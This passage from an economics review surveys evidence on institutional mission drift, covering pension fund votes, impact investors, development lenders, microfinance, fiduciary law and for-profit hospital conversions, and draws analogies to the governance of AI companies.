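Any member of these groups could cause the harm alone and keep the payment, whereas a board of directors usually decides by majority. A mission guardian with a veto can even stop a decision that everyone else supports. If one refusal had been enough to save the mice, the same individual choices would have saved them about 99 percent of the time, though people might have refused less often if they could leave it to someone else. The experimental rule is closer to competition between companies. If five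 companies could each release a dangerous model, four refusals would not prevent the harm if the fifth company went ahead. The results therefore give more reason to worry about rivalry between AI companies than about votes within one board.

### A pension fund that let its members vote

Hart and Zingales expect people to do better when they vote on the harm itself, because a vote matters only when it is decisive. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021), in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, studied such a vote at Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the Dutch retail sector's pension fund, which managed €20.8 billion in 2018. The fund was pressing companies to act on three of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Members could vote to add a fourth, responsible consumption and production, and the board promised to follow the majority.

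Of the 1,669 voters, 67.9 percent were in favour, 10.8 percent were against, and the rest had no opinion. The board kept its promise, and the number of companies the fund talked to about sustainability rose from 394 in 2018 to 568 in 2019. The fund also moved about €7.5 billion of shares toward companies that scored well on the four goals, a change that 74.4 percent of members had supported in a non-binding question. Two years later, in a new, larger sample, 56.5 percent supported the talks with companies and 77.1 percent supported the change in shareholdings.

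It is less clear that members thought they were giving anything up. They read in the survey that returns would not be the only consideration, but saw no estimate of the cost to their pensions. Of the members surveyed, 42 percent did not know how the fourth goal would affect returns, and 17 percent expected it to raise them. Only 208 people expected lower returns, and 58 percent of them voted in favour, so the evidence that members were willing to give up money consists of about 120 votes.

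Only 6.7 percent of those invited took part. Supporters of the Dutch green party were overrepresented by about five percentage points, but older and better-paid members, who tended to be less favourable, were overrepresented too. One member among 1,669 will almost never decide the result, so even slight satisfaction from voting for a good cause may outweigh the expected loss of pension. Members might choose differently if each had to decide alone for the whole fund.

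The fund's second vote, in 2025, made the possible cost clearer. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that members chose whether to stop, keep or expand impact investing, which here meant lending to unlisted firms for projects with a social or environmental aim. The fund told them that this could reduce their pensions. The study's advance registration, *Bringing Democracy to Finance* (Smeets, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), lists the options as 0 percent, 1 percent and 2 to 5 percent. The researchers planned to invite about 220,000 members.

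Of 13,619 voters, 47.9 percent wanted to expand impact investing, 38.6 percent to keep it unchanged and 15.6 percent to stop. (The published shares add up to 102 percent, perhaps because the researchers reweighted the votes to match the membership.) The board committed to raising these investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion. The co-author Bram van der Kroft told the pensions magazine IPE that the voters leaned older, more male and more right-wing. An excess of green enthusiasts therefore probably does not explain the result.

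The sacrifice was still small. If impact investments earned two percentage points a year less than the fund's other assets, the extra €900 million would cost €18 million a year, or less than €18 for each of the fund's more than one million members. The board also kept a good deal of power, since it chose which question to put to the vote.

The question had come from an assembly of 49 randomly selected members, who spent three days hearing experts and debating. Bauer and colleagues found that this deliberation changed members' reasoning but not how much return they would give up. The share who argued from fixed principles fell from 34.9 to 9.3 percent, while the share who weighed consequences rose from 20.9 to 44.2 percent. The researchers attribute this shift to better knowledge of a complicated subject. But the people who gave in during the mouse experiment were also weighing consequences,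 and those who followed a fixed rule did not give in. Better-informed members may thus choose more effective investments but also be easier to persuade that their own refusal is pointless, though no experiment has tested this.

### Paying the same for ten times the effect

The Dutch votes measured whether members support a principle, but not whether they would give up more when more was at stake. *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 196 experienced private investors, also in the Netherlands. Each investor chose repeatedly between two funds for a €1,000 investment. Apart from their fees, the funds were financially identical, but one also paid for a cut in carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers varied the fees to find out how much extra each investor would pay for the cut. They then invested real money according to the choices of some randomly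 drawn investors.

One group could save half a ton of carbon dioxide and was willing to pay an average of €42.49 extra. The other could save five tons and was willing to pay an average of €48.78 extra, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Afterwards, 95 percent of the investors could recall the exact saving, so few had overlooked it. On average, they guessed that saving a ton costs about €100. By that estimate, half a ton was worth about €50, roughly what the first group would pay, and five tons were worth about €500, around ten times what the second group would pay.

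The same people were much more sensitive to the size of a financial return. In a separate test, investors would pay €12.82 for a fund whose past return was half a percentage point higher, and €121.22 for one whose past return was five points higher. Heeb and colleagues repeated the carbon experiment with 125 wealthy people who specialised in impact investing, and they were just as insensitive to the size of the carbon saving. Ordinary investors became slightly more sensitive when they saw the small and large savings side by side, and would then pay 28 percent more for the larger one.

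*Financing Climate Protection* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment with 1,219 German investors, similarly found that a tenfold increase in carbon savings raised willingness to pay by only about 20 percent. Some investors also saw a label with one to five green leaves. A saving of five tons earned three leaves under a strict standard and five under a loose one. Investors responded more to the size of the saving under the strict standard and less under the loose one. More leaves also made them feel better about the fund even when the actual saving was the same. A lenient safety rating for AI models could similarly make owners feel satisfied that they had been cautious while providing little protection.

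Outside the laboratory, investors rarely know the true effect of their investments. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025) found in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* that the median retail investor expects €10,000 in a green fund to offset 10 percent of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert expects 2 percent, and the experts' most common answer is zero.

If people treat safety in the same way, an institution can drift without anyone caring less about its mission. Suppose an AI company's owners will give up at most $50 million for a safety delay, however much harm the delay would prevent. While the company is small, a delay costs $20 million and they accept it. A few years later, its models are far more dangerous and sell far better. The same delay would now prevent a hundred times as much harm but cost $500 million, so they refuse. In the multitask model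 of the theory section, the reward for revenue has grown with the company and the reward for safety has not. A record of cheap safety decisions is therefore weak evidence of how the same owners will act when both the danger and the revenue are large.

Expressing the harm in money may help. Heeb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bonnefon, Landier, Sastry and Thesmar in which companies gave part of their profits to charity, and participants' willingness to pay rose in proportion to the amount given. A safety committee could similarly present a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster as an expected loss of $1 billion and compare it with the revenue that a delay would cost. The estimate would be rough, but a board has time to discuss it and can pay specialists to improve it, which a private investor choosing between two funds cannot easily do.

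## Statistical studies of development lenders and pension funds

Statistical studies examine development banks and pension funds directly. These institutions invest billions, through committees and under legal duties, so they may behave differently from a person in an experiment with €10 at stake. However, researchers seldom see individual decisions. They usually have only aggregate figures, such as the share of risky projects in a portfolio or the size of a typical loan, and must infer whether the institution kept to its goal when doing so cost money.

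### Development banks as startup investors

Development finance institutions (DFIs) take part in about one in six venture capital deals, in which investors buy stakes in young companies. They say they invest to fill gaps that private investors leave. *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?* (Andonov, Li and Smeets, 2025) tests whether they fill those gaps. It covers 344 DFIs from 1995 to 2021 and compares the 2,770 venture funds they invested in with funds that had only conventional investors.

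The mandates of the 30 largest DFIs contain four main goals: building a local venture capital industry, supporting small firms, fostering innovation and promoting sustainable business. A DFI with these goals should be readier than a private investor to back new fund managers and companies at the earliest stage. These are the main differences between investments with and without DFI money, in percentage points:

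| | Developing economies | Developed economies |
|---|---|---|
| Fund is the manager's first in its series | 9.6 less likely | Less likely |
| Deal is at the earliest stage | 3 less likely | 3 less likely |
| Company is in a sector with wide public benefits | 4.5 more likely | No difference |
| Company is in a high-tech sector | No difference | 2 less likely |
| Fund's returns are available to researchers | 4.5 more likely | No difference |
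| Fund's annual return | No difference | 3.3 lower |

The gap in early-stage deals is large for developing economies, where only 12 percent of venture deals are early-stage. Development finance institutions (DFIs) were therefore more cautious than private investors, even though they were supposed to make up for those investors' caution.

Development finance institutions (DFIs) did better on goals that probably cost them little. DFI-backed funds were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to have a woman among their managers, a large difference given that women help manage only 3.5 percent of funds in developing economies and 6.2 percent in developed ones. Backing clean technology or getting a fund to disclose its returns need not reduce profits, and in developing economies DFI-backed funds earned about as much as the others. Backing an unproven manager or a company without a product is riskier.

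Andonov and colleagues also matched each DFI-backed company with a similar one that had only conventional investors. The two groups had similar growth, patenting and numbers of corporate scandals. In developing economies, DFI-backed companies were 4.3 percentage points more likely to raise another round of money, but more of that money came from other DFIs and less from private investors. This is disappointing if DFIs are meant to draw private money into neglected markets.

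### Who makes the decisions

The results were worst for subnational DFIs, which states, provinces or cities finance to invest mainly in their own area. The funds they backed returned about five percentage points a year less than conventional funds, while funds backed by other types of DFI had no such shortfall. Andonov and colleagues suggest that this is because a regional body has fewer companies to choose from, and because it faces less public scrutiny than, say, the World Bank Group's IFC.

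About half of the DFIs are banks or belong to one, and these were less likely than the others to back first-time funds, new managers and early-stage companies. The researchers attribute this to a banking culture focused on avoiding losses. A lender gains little when a borrower does very well but can lose the whole loan when it fails, so caution makes more sense in lending than in venture capital, where a few big successes pay for many failures. But bank-based DFIs were more likely than the others to invest in sectors with wide public benefits, so they had not abandoned their development goals.

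Most DFIs also leave the choice of companies to private fund managers. DFIs invested directly in about 7.5 percent of deals. Those deals were 10.7 percentage points more likely to be at the earliest stage, and they attracted more private money afterwards. This suggests that institutions keep to their goals better when they make the investment decisions themselves. But direct investors tend to be experienced and well-resourced, such as the IFC and France's Bpifrance, and they might have done better with any method.

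The study compares DFIs with other investors rather than with their own earlier behaviour, so it does not show that they drifted. They may have been cautious from the start. It is also unclear how much financial return they had ever promised to give up. In a May 2025 draft, Andonov and colleagues wrote that the mandates covered both financial returns and market failures. By November they concluded that the mandates put market failures first. Yet only a few of the largest DFIs state that they accept below-market returns, and some explicitly seek commercial returns.

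The low returns in developed economies came with little sign of public benefit. Andonov and colleagues do not treat poor returns as evidence that an investor sacrificed income for its mission, since any investor that does badly can claim to have done so on purpose. An institution therefore passes the test of costly choices only if it expected to earn less than it could have and went ahead for the sake of its goal.

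*Development Finance Institutions in Developing Countries* (Léon, 2025) describes a study that comes closer to observing such decisions. Flammer, Giroux and Heal examined 173 IFC deals from 2018 to 2023 that included subsidised finance. The subsidy was larger for projects that promised more environmental or social benefit per dollar, and in countries with greater political risk. The IFC therefore seems to have given up more when the expected benefit was greater, unlike the private investors in the carbon experiments. However, donors usually provide the subsidised part of such deals, so the results show how carefully the IFC spends money set aside for subsidies, not how much of its own profit it would give up.

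A DFI's source of funding may also affect how much risk it takes. Léon cites Attridge and Novak's comparison of six national DFIs, in which the two most cautious, France's Proparco and the Netherlands' FMO, both relied on market borrowing. A DFI that borrows this way needs a good credit rating, which risky loans in poor countries can endanger. With only six institutions, the pattern could be a coincidence, but Léon reports that three larger development banks that wanted to keep their access to capital markets also converged on low-risk lending.

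### DFIs as judges of their own success

Many studies have examined the benefits of development finance institutions (DFIs). Attridge, Calleja and Gouett (2019) reviewed 43 of them for the British government in *The impact of development finance institutions*. They found strong evidence that DFI investments create jobs and moderate evidence that they improve access to goods and services, mainly by adding to the energy supply. The few studies that looked at poverty found no effect.

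DFIs wrote 14 of the 43 studies, and organisations they hired wrote another 21. Academics wrote only one. Léon later criticised the review on these grounds, adding that none of the studies had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal on the major lists. The reviewers had themselves reported who wrote the studies and warned that even the independent ones relied heavily on the DFIs' data. Many studies also counted every job at a supported company as a result of the investment but did not account for what would have happened without it.

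The job figures vary widely. IFC-commissioned studies estimated that $1 million of investment created 31 jobs in Jordan and 650 in Sri Lanka. The real difference may be large, but most of these jobs are indirect ones that consultants estimate with economic models rather than count. The finding on poverty is a little more credible than the one on jobs, because DFIs would have had good reason to publicise a reduction in poverty. It is still weak evidence, since so few studies looked for one.

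Counting jobs can also miss serious harm. In a working paper that Léon describes, Ganson and colleagues compared areas around IFC projects with similar areas elsewhere between 1994 and 2022. On average, a project was followed by 7.6 additional armed conflict events in the next year. The effects were larger for capital-intensive projects, which give people more to fight over. The areas may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, but if the estimate is roughly right, a DFI could meet its employment target while making the people near its projects less safe.

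Governments now often judge development finance institutions (DFIs) by how much private money they attract. In 2024, DFIs and development banks reported attracting a record $109 billion for low- and middle-income countries, but the amount for low-income countries fell by 36 percent, according to *New Ambitions, Old Business Models*, a post from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank. Private investors are easiest to attract to places where they would almost have gone anyway. CGD contrasts this with a deal that is trivial by volume alone, in which FMO put $1.25 million into a new Ghanaian fund. The fund then raised $35 million, mostly from Ghanaian pension funds that might invest more at home in future.

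This is much like the case of the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, except that here the measured goal is also a public one. Adding a safety measure beside the profit measure may therefore not be enough.

### Loan size as a measure of mission

Microfinance has produced the largest statistical literature on mission drift, partly because thousands of lenders publish comparable figures. Researchers want to know whether these lenders still serve the poor. Few lenders record their clients' incomes, so most studies use average loan size instead, often divided by the country's income per person. Poor people usually borrow less, so a rising average suggests that a lender has moved to richer clients.

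Lenders are tempted to drift toward larger loans because small ones are expensive to make. A loan officer may need as long to assess and visit someone who borrows $100 as someone who borrows $1,000, but the larger loan earns ten times the interest at the same rate. *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders* (Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández, 2022) studied 534 lenders and found that those with smaller average loans spent more on staff relative to their assets. Cost is probably not the only motive for larger loans, as the theoretical paper *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) argues.

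Average loan size can rise without any poor client losing out. Suppose a lender with 1,000 clients who each borrow $200 keeps them all and adds 500 shopkeepers who each borrow $1,000. The average loan rises to $467, and a study based on loan size would record drift. Loans also grow when clients prosper and want to borrow more, which is what microfinance was meant to achieve.

Average loan size can also fail to reveal mission drift, which may be a worse error than indicating drift where there is none. It gives some information about who the clients are but very little about whether the loans are good for them. A lender that presses a third small loan on a poor family can keep its average low and appear entirely faithful to its mission. Before the 2010 crisis in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, lenders expanded aggressively and left many clients with more debt than they could repay.

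Some researchers add the share of women among borrowers, since many lenders aim to serve women. Both measures carry some information about a lender's mission. Serrano-Cinca and colleagues cite a study that compared lenders' mission statements with their practices. Lenders that claimed to fight poverty made significantly smaller loans, and women made up 80.5 percent of clients at lenders that emphasised women. The measures are probably better for distinguishing types of lender than for showing that a particular lender has changed.

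### Why the microfinance studies disagree

*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) found no drift in the industry as a whole, using data that rating agencies had collected on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. The average loan did not grow, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled over the same period. Rural lending became more common, as did lending to groups, which suits people without collateral. The only sign of drift was that fewer lenders reported a preference for women.

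In *From NGOs to banks*, D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016) followed 66 lenders that had turned from charities into companies with shareholders. The average loan rose from $566 before the change to $1,368 after it, with the sharpest increase in the year of the change and the year after. Dividing loan size by national income per person did not alter the result. Donations and subsidised loans to the lenders fell, and their commercial borrowing grew.

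These findings can both be true. For example, 100 lenders might each have an average loan of $500. If ten of them bring in shareholders and their average rises to $1,300, while 20 new charities start up and lend $100 at a time, the average across all 120 lenders is still $500. Something similar may have happened in Mersland and Strøm's data, because they note that lenders with smaller loans may have joined the sample later. An industry can keep to its mission because new institutions replace those that drift, but this does little for people who depend on an institution that has drifted.

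Mersland and Strøm's data also contain evidence for the drift theory. Lenders that made more profit per client tended to make larger loans. So did lenders with higher costs per client, and costs mattered more than profit. A lender that becomes more efficient can therefore seek higher profits without moving to richer clients. This suggests that an institution of any legal form can help protect its mission by reducing the money or time needed to pursue it. At an AI company, for example, managers would gain less by skipping safety tests if the tests took a day instead of a month.

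The largest of these studies, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, covers 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. Commercial lenders had more borrowers and larger average loans, which fits the model in which outside capital lets a lender reach more people while serving fewer of the poorest. But becoming commercial did not significantly improve financial performance. If that is right, some lenders may have moved away from the poor without gaining much financially. The figures are self-reported, though the researchers excluded lenders with the lowest-quality data.

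*Mission Drift in Microfinance*, a smaller comparison of 600 lenders, also associates rapid commercialisation with larger loans, and finds younger lenders more vulnerable to mission drift. Because it uses data from 2007 alone, it cannot rule out that the lenders commercialising fast that year had richer clients all along.

D'Espallier and colleagues' study is a better test of the rival theories because it follows the same institutions before and after investors arrive. Loan sizes jumped just when shareholders came in, which favours the drift theories. But investors' money, a new legal form and usually a banking regulator all arrived at about the same time, and lenders that already wanted to serve richer clients may have been more likely to convert. The study therefore cannot show whether a charity would have changed in the same way if it had taken investors' money but kept its old board,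 a situation closer to OpenAI's.

The clients who remained also paid less on average, with interest and fees as a share of loans 3.9 percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected without the conversion. The average number of savers rose from about 8,000 to 53,000. D'Espallier and colleagues conclude only that they cannot rule out mission drift. None of these studies records a lender turning away a poor applicant to serve a richer one. They all rely on averages, which are consistent with both a lender that abandons the poor and one that keeps serving them while adding other clients.

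### What pension funds give up

Researchers can measure forgone money more directly with pension funds, because they can compare the returns on the investments the funds chose, though low returns are again hard to interpret. In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018) studied the private-equity investments of American public pension funds, which are stakes in funds that own unlisted companies and property. Pension funds with more state officials on their boards earned lower returns. The officials were relatively well educated in finance, so a lack of financial knowledge does not explain the result.

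Politics seemed to explain the pattern better. Part of the shortfall came from poor investments that were politically convenient, and returns were worse where the officials had received more campaign money from the financial industry. Boards with many trustees elected by the fund's members also underperformed, apparently because these trustees had less financial experience, but the gap was smaller.

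These funds lost money for reasons that had little to do with protecting people. A board that can put other goals above profit may serve a public purpose, but it may also favor its friends. This is a problem for proposals to have a government appoint the mission guardian of an AI company. Such a guardian would not depend on investors, but it might delay a model to please a minister or approve one to help a local employer.

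Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact Investing*, studied 159 venture funds that aim for both profit and social benefit. They tried to separate the returns investors gave up deliberately from those lost to bad luck. Andonov and colleagues estimated that these funds returned 4.6 percentage points a year less than ordinary venture funds. That figure measures actual returns, which the investors could not have known beforehand.

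Barber and colleagues estimated the return an investor could have expected from each fund at the start, then looked at which funds investors chose. If an investor is as likely to choose an impact fund as an ordinary fund with a higher expected return, the difference is the return that investor is willing to give up for impact. They estimated it at between 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points a year. With a difference of 3 points, $100 grows to $197 in ten years at 7 percent a year, instead of $259 at 10 percent.

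Development organisations, foundations and public pension funds were among those willing to accept lower returns on impact funds. Investors legally restricted from making such sacrifices, including those covered by the federal law on company pensions, were much less willing. This is some of the best evidence that formal duties affect costly choices, although people who care about impact may also choose to work for institutions that allow these sacrifices. Trustees of public pension funds may also have been responding to political pressure. Impact funds were a small part of most portfolios, so the results do not show that these investors would accept a similar loss on all their investments.

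The finding that development organisations accept lower returns in exchange for impact may be compatible with the caution of DFIs in the venture capital study, because impact funds make up only a small fraction of the funds that DFIs back. An institution may sacrifice returns in a few funds with a social label and behave like any other investor in the rest.

### The cost of selling shares

Many pension funds have sold their shares in tobacco or fossil fuel companies, and the cost of doing so depends heavily on the period studied. *Fossil Fuel Divestment and Portfolio Performance* (Trinks, Scholtens and colleagues, 2018) found that excluding fossil fuel shares would not have significantly hurt an American stock portfolio between 1927 and 2016. In 2023, researchers at the University of Waterloo estimated that a group of large American public pension funds would have been about $21 billion richer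 if they had sold their energy shares a decade earlier. But in 2022, American energy shares rose by more than half while the overall market fell by almost a fifth, so a fund that sold just before then would have missed those gains.

If nobody can say beforehand whether a sale will cost money, it is a poor test of commitment. The tobacco policy of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, is a better one:

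- The goal was to stay out of tobacco shares, which the fund had decided to sell in 2000.
- The fund's consultant, Wilshire, estimated the cost at about $3 billion by the end of 2014.
- The board had the power to decide, and its staff recommended lifting the ban.
- In December 2016 the board's investment committee voted 9 to 3 to keep the ban and extend it to money that outside firms managed.

The trustees went ahead despite a large estimated loss and professional advice to stop, so their choice was costly. But the loss was fairly small for a fund of about $300 billion, at roughly 0.1 percent of assets a year over 14 years. The trustees were also mainly giving up other people's money, because California's public employers, and ultimately its taxpayers, would have to make up most of any shortfall. A single well-documented vote is better evidence of how a board treats its principles than an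 average over hundreds of funds, but it cannot show how many other boards would have voted the same way.

### What the law lets trustees sacrifice

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs American company pension plans. It requires trustees to act solely in the interest of the plan's members and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "benefits" here means financial benefits. A trustee may consider climate change as a risk to an investment's value, but may not accept a lower return to limit climate change.

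The Labor Department's 2022 rule allowed trustees to use other goals only as a tiebreaker between investments that served members' financial interests equally well. In May 2025 the department said it would replace even this rule.

Public pension funds come under state law, which can give trustees slightly more freedom to accept lower returns for the sake of other goals. In 1989 Maryland's highest court let Baltimore require its pension funds to sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa, reasoning that a very small cost did not breach the trustees' duties. The cost of CalPERS's tobacco ban was on a similar scale. Neither case suggests that trustees could give up several percentage points of return a year across a whole fund.

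The plaintiff in *Spence v. American Airlines* proved no loss. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued over the airline's retirement plan because BlackRock, which managed the plan's index funds, used the shares' votes to promote environmental and social goals. The funds were ordinary ones without an ESG label. In January 2025 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the airline had been prudent, because it had followed normal industry practice, but disloyal. It had let its own corporate goals and its ties to BlackRock, which was also a large shareholder in the airline, influence how it ran the plan.

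In September 2025 O'Connor awarded no damages because the members had not shown that they lost money, but he ordered the airline to keep such goals out of the plan's management. The order was therefore based on motive rather than financial loss. Trustees who read the ruling may avoid even free or profitable measures that sound ethically motivated, so a decline in ESG voting after 2025 could reflect fear of lawsuits even if what trustees want has not changed.

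This limits what pension funds can do about AI companies. Trustees of an ERISA plan could support a slower release of a dangerous model only by arguing that this protects members' savings. A fund that owns the whole market might be able to argue this. Suppose it has $100 billion, including $5 billion in companies developing AI, and a delay would take 1 percent, or $50 million, off the value of those AI holdings. If the delay cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.3 percentage points, and the disaster would destroy a fifth of the other $95 billion, the delay saves the fund $57 million on average. The trustees would still have to defend the 0.3-point estimate in court, and nobody knows how to measure that reduction.

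### State laws and the retreat from climate alliances

Some states have set goals for their public funds by law. Illinois has required public funds to consider sustainability since 2020, and in 2021 Maine ordered its pension fund to sell its fossil fuel investments by 2026. Maine's order is subject to the trustees' fiduciary duties, so the fund can refuse if selling would cost too much. Lawmakers could take credit for the goal and leave the trustees responsible for the returns.

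Laws against ESG can create the same conflict between financial and non-financial goals. Florida's 2023 law requires public funds to consider only financial factors. Texas and Oklahoma went further and sought to protect a local industry by telling public funds to stop dealing with financial firms that, in the states' view, boycott oil and gas companies. In 2023 Oklahoma's public employees' pension fund estimated that leaving BlackRock and State Street would cost about $10 million. Its board put members' money first and voted to use an exemption in the law to stay with both firms. A state judge blocked the Oklahoma law in 2024 after a retired public employee argued that it put politics above pensions.

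The withdrawals from climate alliances were more dramatic but are harder to interpret. BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its work days later. It then planned to relaunch in 2026 without requiring members to aim for net-zero emissions by 2050. The largest American banks had left a similar alliance for banks by early 2025. Several European banks followed, and the alliance closed in October.

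Leaving an alliance changes an institution's public promises but not necessarily its investments. BlackRock told clients that its departure would not affect how it managed their money. If that is true, its membership had made little difference either. Most of these firms joined when membership brought good publicity and few obligations, and many dropped their promises when keeping them threatened to become expensive. By late 2024, Texas and ten other states were suing BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings and climate commitments to reduce coal production.

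Most of these firms had no dual mandate. They manage other people's money for a fee, and nobody had given them a legal duty to protect the climate. Some pension funds, which own the money, wanted managers closer to their own views on sustainability. In 2025 the British People's Pension moved £28 billion away from State Street, and the Dutch healthcare workers' fund PFZW took about €14 billion from BlackRock. Switching managers incurs fees and trading costs, but neither fund appears to have faced a large loss of returns. The switches are therefore evidence that the funds cared about sustainability, but not of how much money they would have been willing to lose for it.

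## Statistical studies of ownership and safety outcomes

Researchers can count deaths in health care, whereas studies of lenders and pension funds measure money and portfolios. They can compare American hospitals and nursing homes that do similar work under nonprofit, for-profit and government owners. Many of these institutions have also changed owners, so researchers can compare the same institution before and after the change.

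### Private equity in nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied nursing homes bought by private equity firms. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years, and their managers typically keep 20 percent of the gain. The data cover 1,674 purchased homes and 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65. The study compared the purchased homes only with other for-profit homes, so its results show the effect of a stronger profit motive rather than the effect of a nonprofit giving up its status.

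A simple comparison of death rates would be misleading because patients are not randomly assigned to homes. After a purchase, homes took in healthier patients, who were less likely to have dementia or need help with daily activities, so a home could give worse care without its death rate rising much. When the researchers compared each home with its own past and adjusted for patients' recorded illnesses, deaths during the stay or in the following 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points, about 2 percent of the average rate.

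The study used distance to account for differences that the records did not show. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and the median patient lived 4.8 miles from theirs. Someone who lives closer to a private equity home than to any other is more likely to go there, for reasons that have little to do with health. Living five miles closer to a private equity home, relative to the nearest alternative, raised the chance of entering one by 2.6 percentage points. If it also raised the death rate by about 0.05 percentage points, then going to such a home would raise a patient's risk of death by 0.05/0.026, or about 2 percentage points.

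Using a fuller version of this calculation, Gupta and colleagues estimated an increase of two percentage points in the death rate. This is 11 percent of the average rate, or about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The method assumes that distance affects deaths only through the choice of home. That cannot be proved, but patients who lived relatively near private equity homes were very similar in age and health to those who lived further away. The firms preferred to buy large, urban homes with low ratings, so the result may not apply to other homes. Death rates at the homes they bought had not been rising before the purchases.

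The changes in staffing fit the multitask model well. Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, worked about 3 percent fewer hours per patient. Registered nurses, whom a home needs in sufficient numbers to qualify for Medicare payments, worked about 10 percent more. Relative to each group's usual risk, deaths rose 14 percent among healthier patients and 8 percent among sicker ones. Healthier patients may depend more on an assistant who has time to help them to the toilet or prevent an infection. But the researchers calculated that the loss of front-line staff would explain only about 0.25 of the 2 points, so most of the effect still lacks a firm explanation.

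Other studies have found less harm. According to Gupta and colleagues, Huang and Bowblis also used distance and found little decline in quality among long-term residents of five chains in Ohio, but did not study deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced little. In two studies of the Covid-19 pandemic, private equity homes did as well as other homes or better.

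These results are compatible with an average rise of 11 percent. In Gupta and colleagues' own data, patients who readily went to a private equity home because it was close fared worst, while those least inclined to choose one may have benefited slightly. The evidence is mixed, so it would be unwise to assume that every such purchase leads to more deaths.

### Hospitals that became for-profit

Nonprofit hospitals that become for-profit allow a more direct test of whether legal form matters. In *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) studied 73,503 hospital admissions of elderly Americans between 1984 and 1995. Their sample included 133 government or nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit and 81 for-profit hospitals that became government or nonprofit.

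Patients admitted one to two years after a hospital became for-profit were about 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year of admission than patients admitted at least five years before the change. The average one-year death rate in the whole sample was 27 percent. The difference disappeared from the third year after the change onward. Staffing and wages fell sharply around the time of the change and then partly recovered.

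Picone and colleagues suggest that new managers cut skilled staff to raise profits, then eased the cuts when they saw the results. They found no similar rise in deaths when for-profit hospitals became nonprofit or public, which weighs against the explanation that any change of owner temporarily disrupts a hospital. The size of the effect is very uncertain. Only about 200 of the admissions fell in the crucial one-to-two-year period, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 percentage points.

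Joynt, Orav and Jha found no such harm in 2014. They compared 237 converting hospitals with 631 similar ones, using data on more than 1.8 million Medicare patients at the converting hospitals alone (*Hospital for-profit conversion no impact on quality of care*). The converting hospitals' finances improved, while their death rates and share of poor or minority patients did not change (AJMC, *Financial, Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For-Profit Status*). Jha called a focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "a distraction" (Harvard Gazette, *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014). Joynt was more careful, saying that quality had not suffered "in the ways that we could measure quality" (Times-Republican, *From non-profit to for-profit*, 2016).

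There are several possible reasons for the disagreement:

- With so few admissions in the crucial period, Picone and colleagues may have overestimated the harm by chance.
- The harm they found lasted about two years. A study that averages over a longer period after conversion would find a smaller effect.
- The newer study used records from 2002 to 2010, when hospitals may have faced different pressures than in the 1980s.
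- Picone and colleagues found a clear rise only in deaths within a year. Their estimate for deaths within 30 days was not statistically significant. Sloan (2002), in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, likewise found no change in deaths inside the hospital, but more pneumonia complications.

Both studies also have the problem that hospitals often convert because they are in financial trouble. If the alternative is closure or years without investment, a new owner with money may improve care enough to hide the damage done by a stronger profit motive. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) tries to avoid this problem by using differences in state law. Some states require the attorney general or a health agency to approve conversions, which makes them less likely for reasons unrelated to any one hospital's finances. The paper therefore estimates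 the effect of conversions that happened because the law made them easier.

Researchers found that hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (insurance for people with low incomes), and kept fewer intensive care beds for trauma and psychiatric patients. They performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Patient satisfaction fell, and emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals became busier. Yet the converted hospitals were no more profitable overall, because they now paid taxes and received less public support.

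Herpfer and colleagues conclude that the services hospitals cut were ones they had needed to provide to keep their federal tax exemption. Nonprofit hospitals may therefore have protected these services partly to avoid losing money, and not only because their boards cared about the mission. Those boards may not protect the mission especially well, since *Control Without Ownership*, by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, finds that nonprofit hospital boards are unusually large and face weak outside oversight.

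### Privatisation and newer studies

Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Privatization*, studied 258 public hospitals that private operators took over between 2000 and 2018. They estimate that by the end of the period these takeovers led to about 920 additional deaths and saved local governments $694 million each year. That is about $750,000 saved per additional death, while American agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Private operators can be nonprofit, so a nonprofit charter alone may not protect patients when the operator's task is to end a hospital's losses.

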